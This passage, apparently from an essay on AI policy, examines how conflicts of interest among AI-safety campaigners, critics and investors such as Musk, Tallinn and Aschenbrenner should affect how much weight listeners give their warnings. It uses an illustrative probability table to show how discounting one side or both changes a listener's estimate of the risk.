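The rise in hostile posts is weaker evidence of a campaign, because people in general were posting more about AI after Coxon's thread spread. Suppose hostile posts rose from 100 a day to 500 while all posts about AI safety rose from 1,000 to 10,000. A chart of the hostile posts would show a fivefold increase, although their share of the discussion had halved. To tell an organized campaign from an ordinary argument, a researcher would need to count the friendly posts too, and check whether accounts with industry ties reacted faster or in more similar words than other accounts.

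Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks. This is a sensible way to find the loudest critics, but it can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. Some of the loudest had no ties that he knew of, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. People with no common sponsor can look coordinated because they write about the same news on the same day.

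AI tools can sort 10,000 posts quickly, but somebody has to check a sample by hand, because a program that searches for hostile words can mistake a post quoting an insult for the insult itself. The nine categories are also broad. One was the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which a law professor could make without attacking anybody.

Johnston also has a stake, as the founder of the Midas Project. In late 2024, when it was a one-man operation, the Midas Project told prospective donors that its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. A critic could use Johnston's own method to trace his funding through that fund to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor.

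Parker Thayer had done much the same from the other side, tracing links to Tallinn and Moskovitz from the accounts that first spread Coxon's post. Both men found real connections, and both wanted to use them to show that an opponent's campaign was artificial. Connections explain why somebody would be eager to post, but to show that he was paid, an investigator needs a contract, an invoice or leaked instructions. In a related case, Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* found that one participant in an earlier campaign was a recruiter for a marketing firm that pays influencers, but conceded that this was "not a smoking gun".

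### Investors who warn

Some investors warn about AI, and whether their warnings help their holdings depends mostly on what they want governments to do about the risks.

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Only OpenAI had a system that powerful, and Musk was setting up xAI at about that time, so the pause would have given his new company time to catch up. His warning therefore deserved much less weight. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks. The bill would have applied to xAI's large models too, so his support was better evidence that he was sincere. His endorsement of Amodei's slowdown is harder to interpret. A slowdown might help xAI by holding back its rivals, but hurt its owner, SpaceX, if Anthropic then bought less data center capacity.

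Tallinn also signed the 2023 letter, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI and could have used the six-month pause to catch up. Anthropic is now one of the leaders, so he would lose more from such a pause today. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, has since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A prohibition would presumably wipe out much of the value of his Anthropic shares. He would lose less from rules that Anthropic already follows, so listeners would learn very little from his support for them.

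Leopold Aschenbrenner is the investor whose warning most closely matches his investments. OpenAI fired him in 2024 from the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and warned that China might steal the technology. He urged America to build enormous data centers and power plants at home, guard its AI laboratories like military secrets and eventually put the work under government control. He then started an investment fund with the same name, which bets on the companies that supply AI with computing power and electricity. The fund would benefit greatly if America built the data centers and power plants he called for.

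His investments show that he believes what he wrote about rapid AI progress. The fund loses money if progress stalls, so he has little reason to pretend. The investments don't show that he thinks superintelligence would be dangerous, because the fund would make the same bets if he thought it would be harmless. If he called for a long pause, that would deserve much more weight than anything in the essay, because a pause would reduce the value of nearly everything the fund owns.

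### When a listener discounts both sides

A listener who discounts both the safety campaigner and the investor may end up believing roughly what she believed before either spoke. The invented figures used earlier for interested experts illustrate this, and also how large her error can be if she is suspicious of only one of them. She starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. She then hears a warning from someone who earns money by warning and a reassurance from someone who earns money by staying quiet, and assumes that neither influenced the other.

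| Whom she discounts | Her belief that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only the person who warns | 4% |
| Only the person who reassures | 24% |
| Both | 11% |

Two people who both start at 10% and hear the same two speakers can therefore end at 4% and 24%, because each reasonably corrects for one speaker's interest but forgets to correct for the other's.

Discounting both statements doesn't always return her to her original estimate. If she decides that the investor would reassure people whatever the facts, his statement gives her no evidence, and the campaigner's warning raises her estimate to 15%. Each discount has to match that speaker's record, so the two will be equal only by coincidence.

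Real audiences probably often forget the second correction when forgetting it suits them. The students who priced used cars gave extra weight to whichever estimate favored the side they were advising. In a well-known 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. Each group thought the study it agreed with was better done, and said afterwards that it was more convinced than before. Neither study named a funder, so the experiment can't show what disclosure would add. But a reader who knows that both sides took money has an easy reason to reject the study she dislikes, and no similar pressure to examine the other.

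The experiments with two advisers come closer, but only one adviser had a conflict of interest, so participants could compare that adviser's opinion with one from an adviser who had none. An audience that learns of conflicts on both sides can't make that comparison. A newspaper could at least print both speakers' interests next to their claims, in the same article and in equal detail, so that a reader who corrects for one is reminded to correct for the other.

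If a listener discounts both sides properly, her answer will depend mainly on the 10% she started with. She has to get that figure from evidence that doesn't depend on either speaker's word, such as test results that outsiders have repeated or documented incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.
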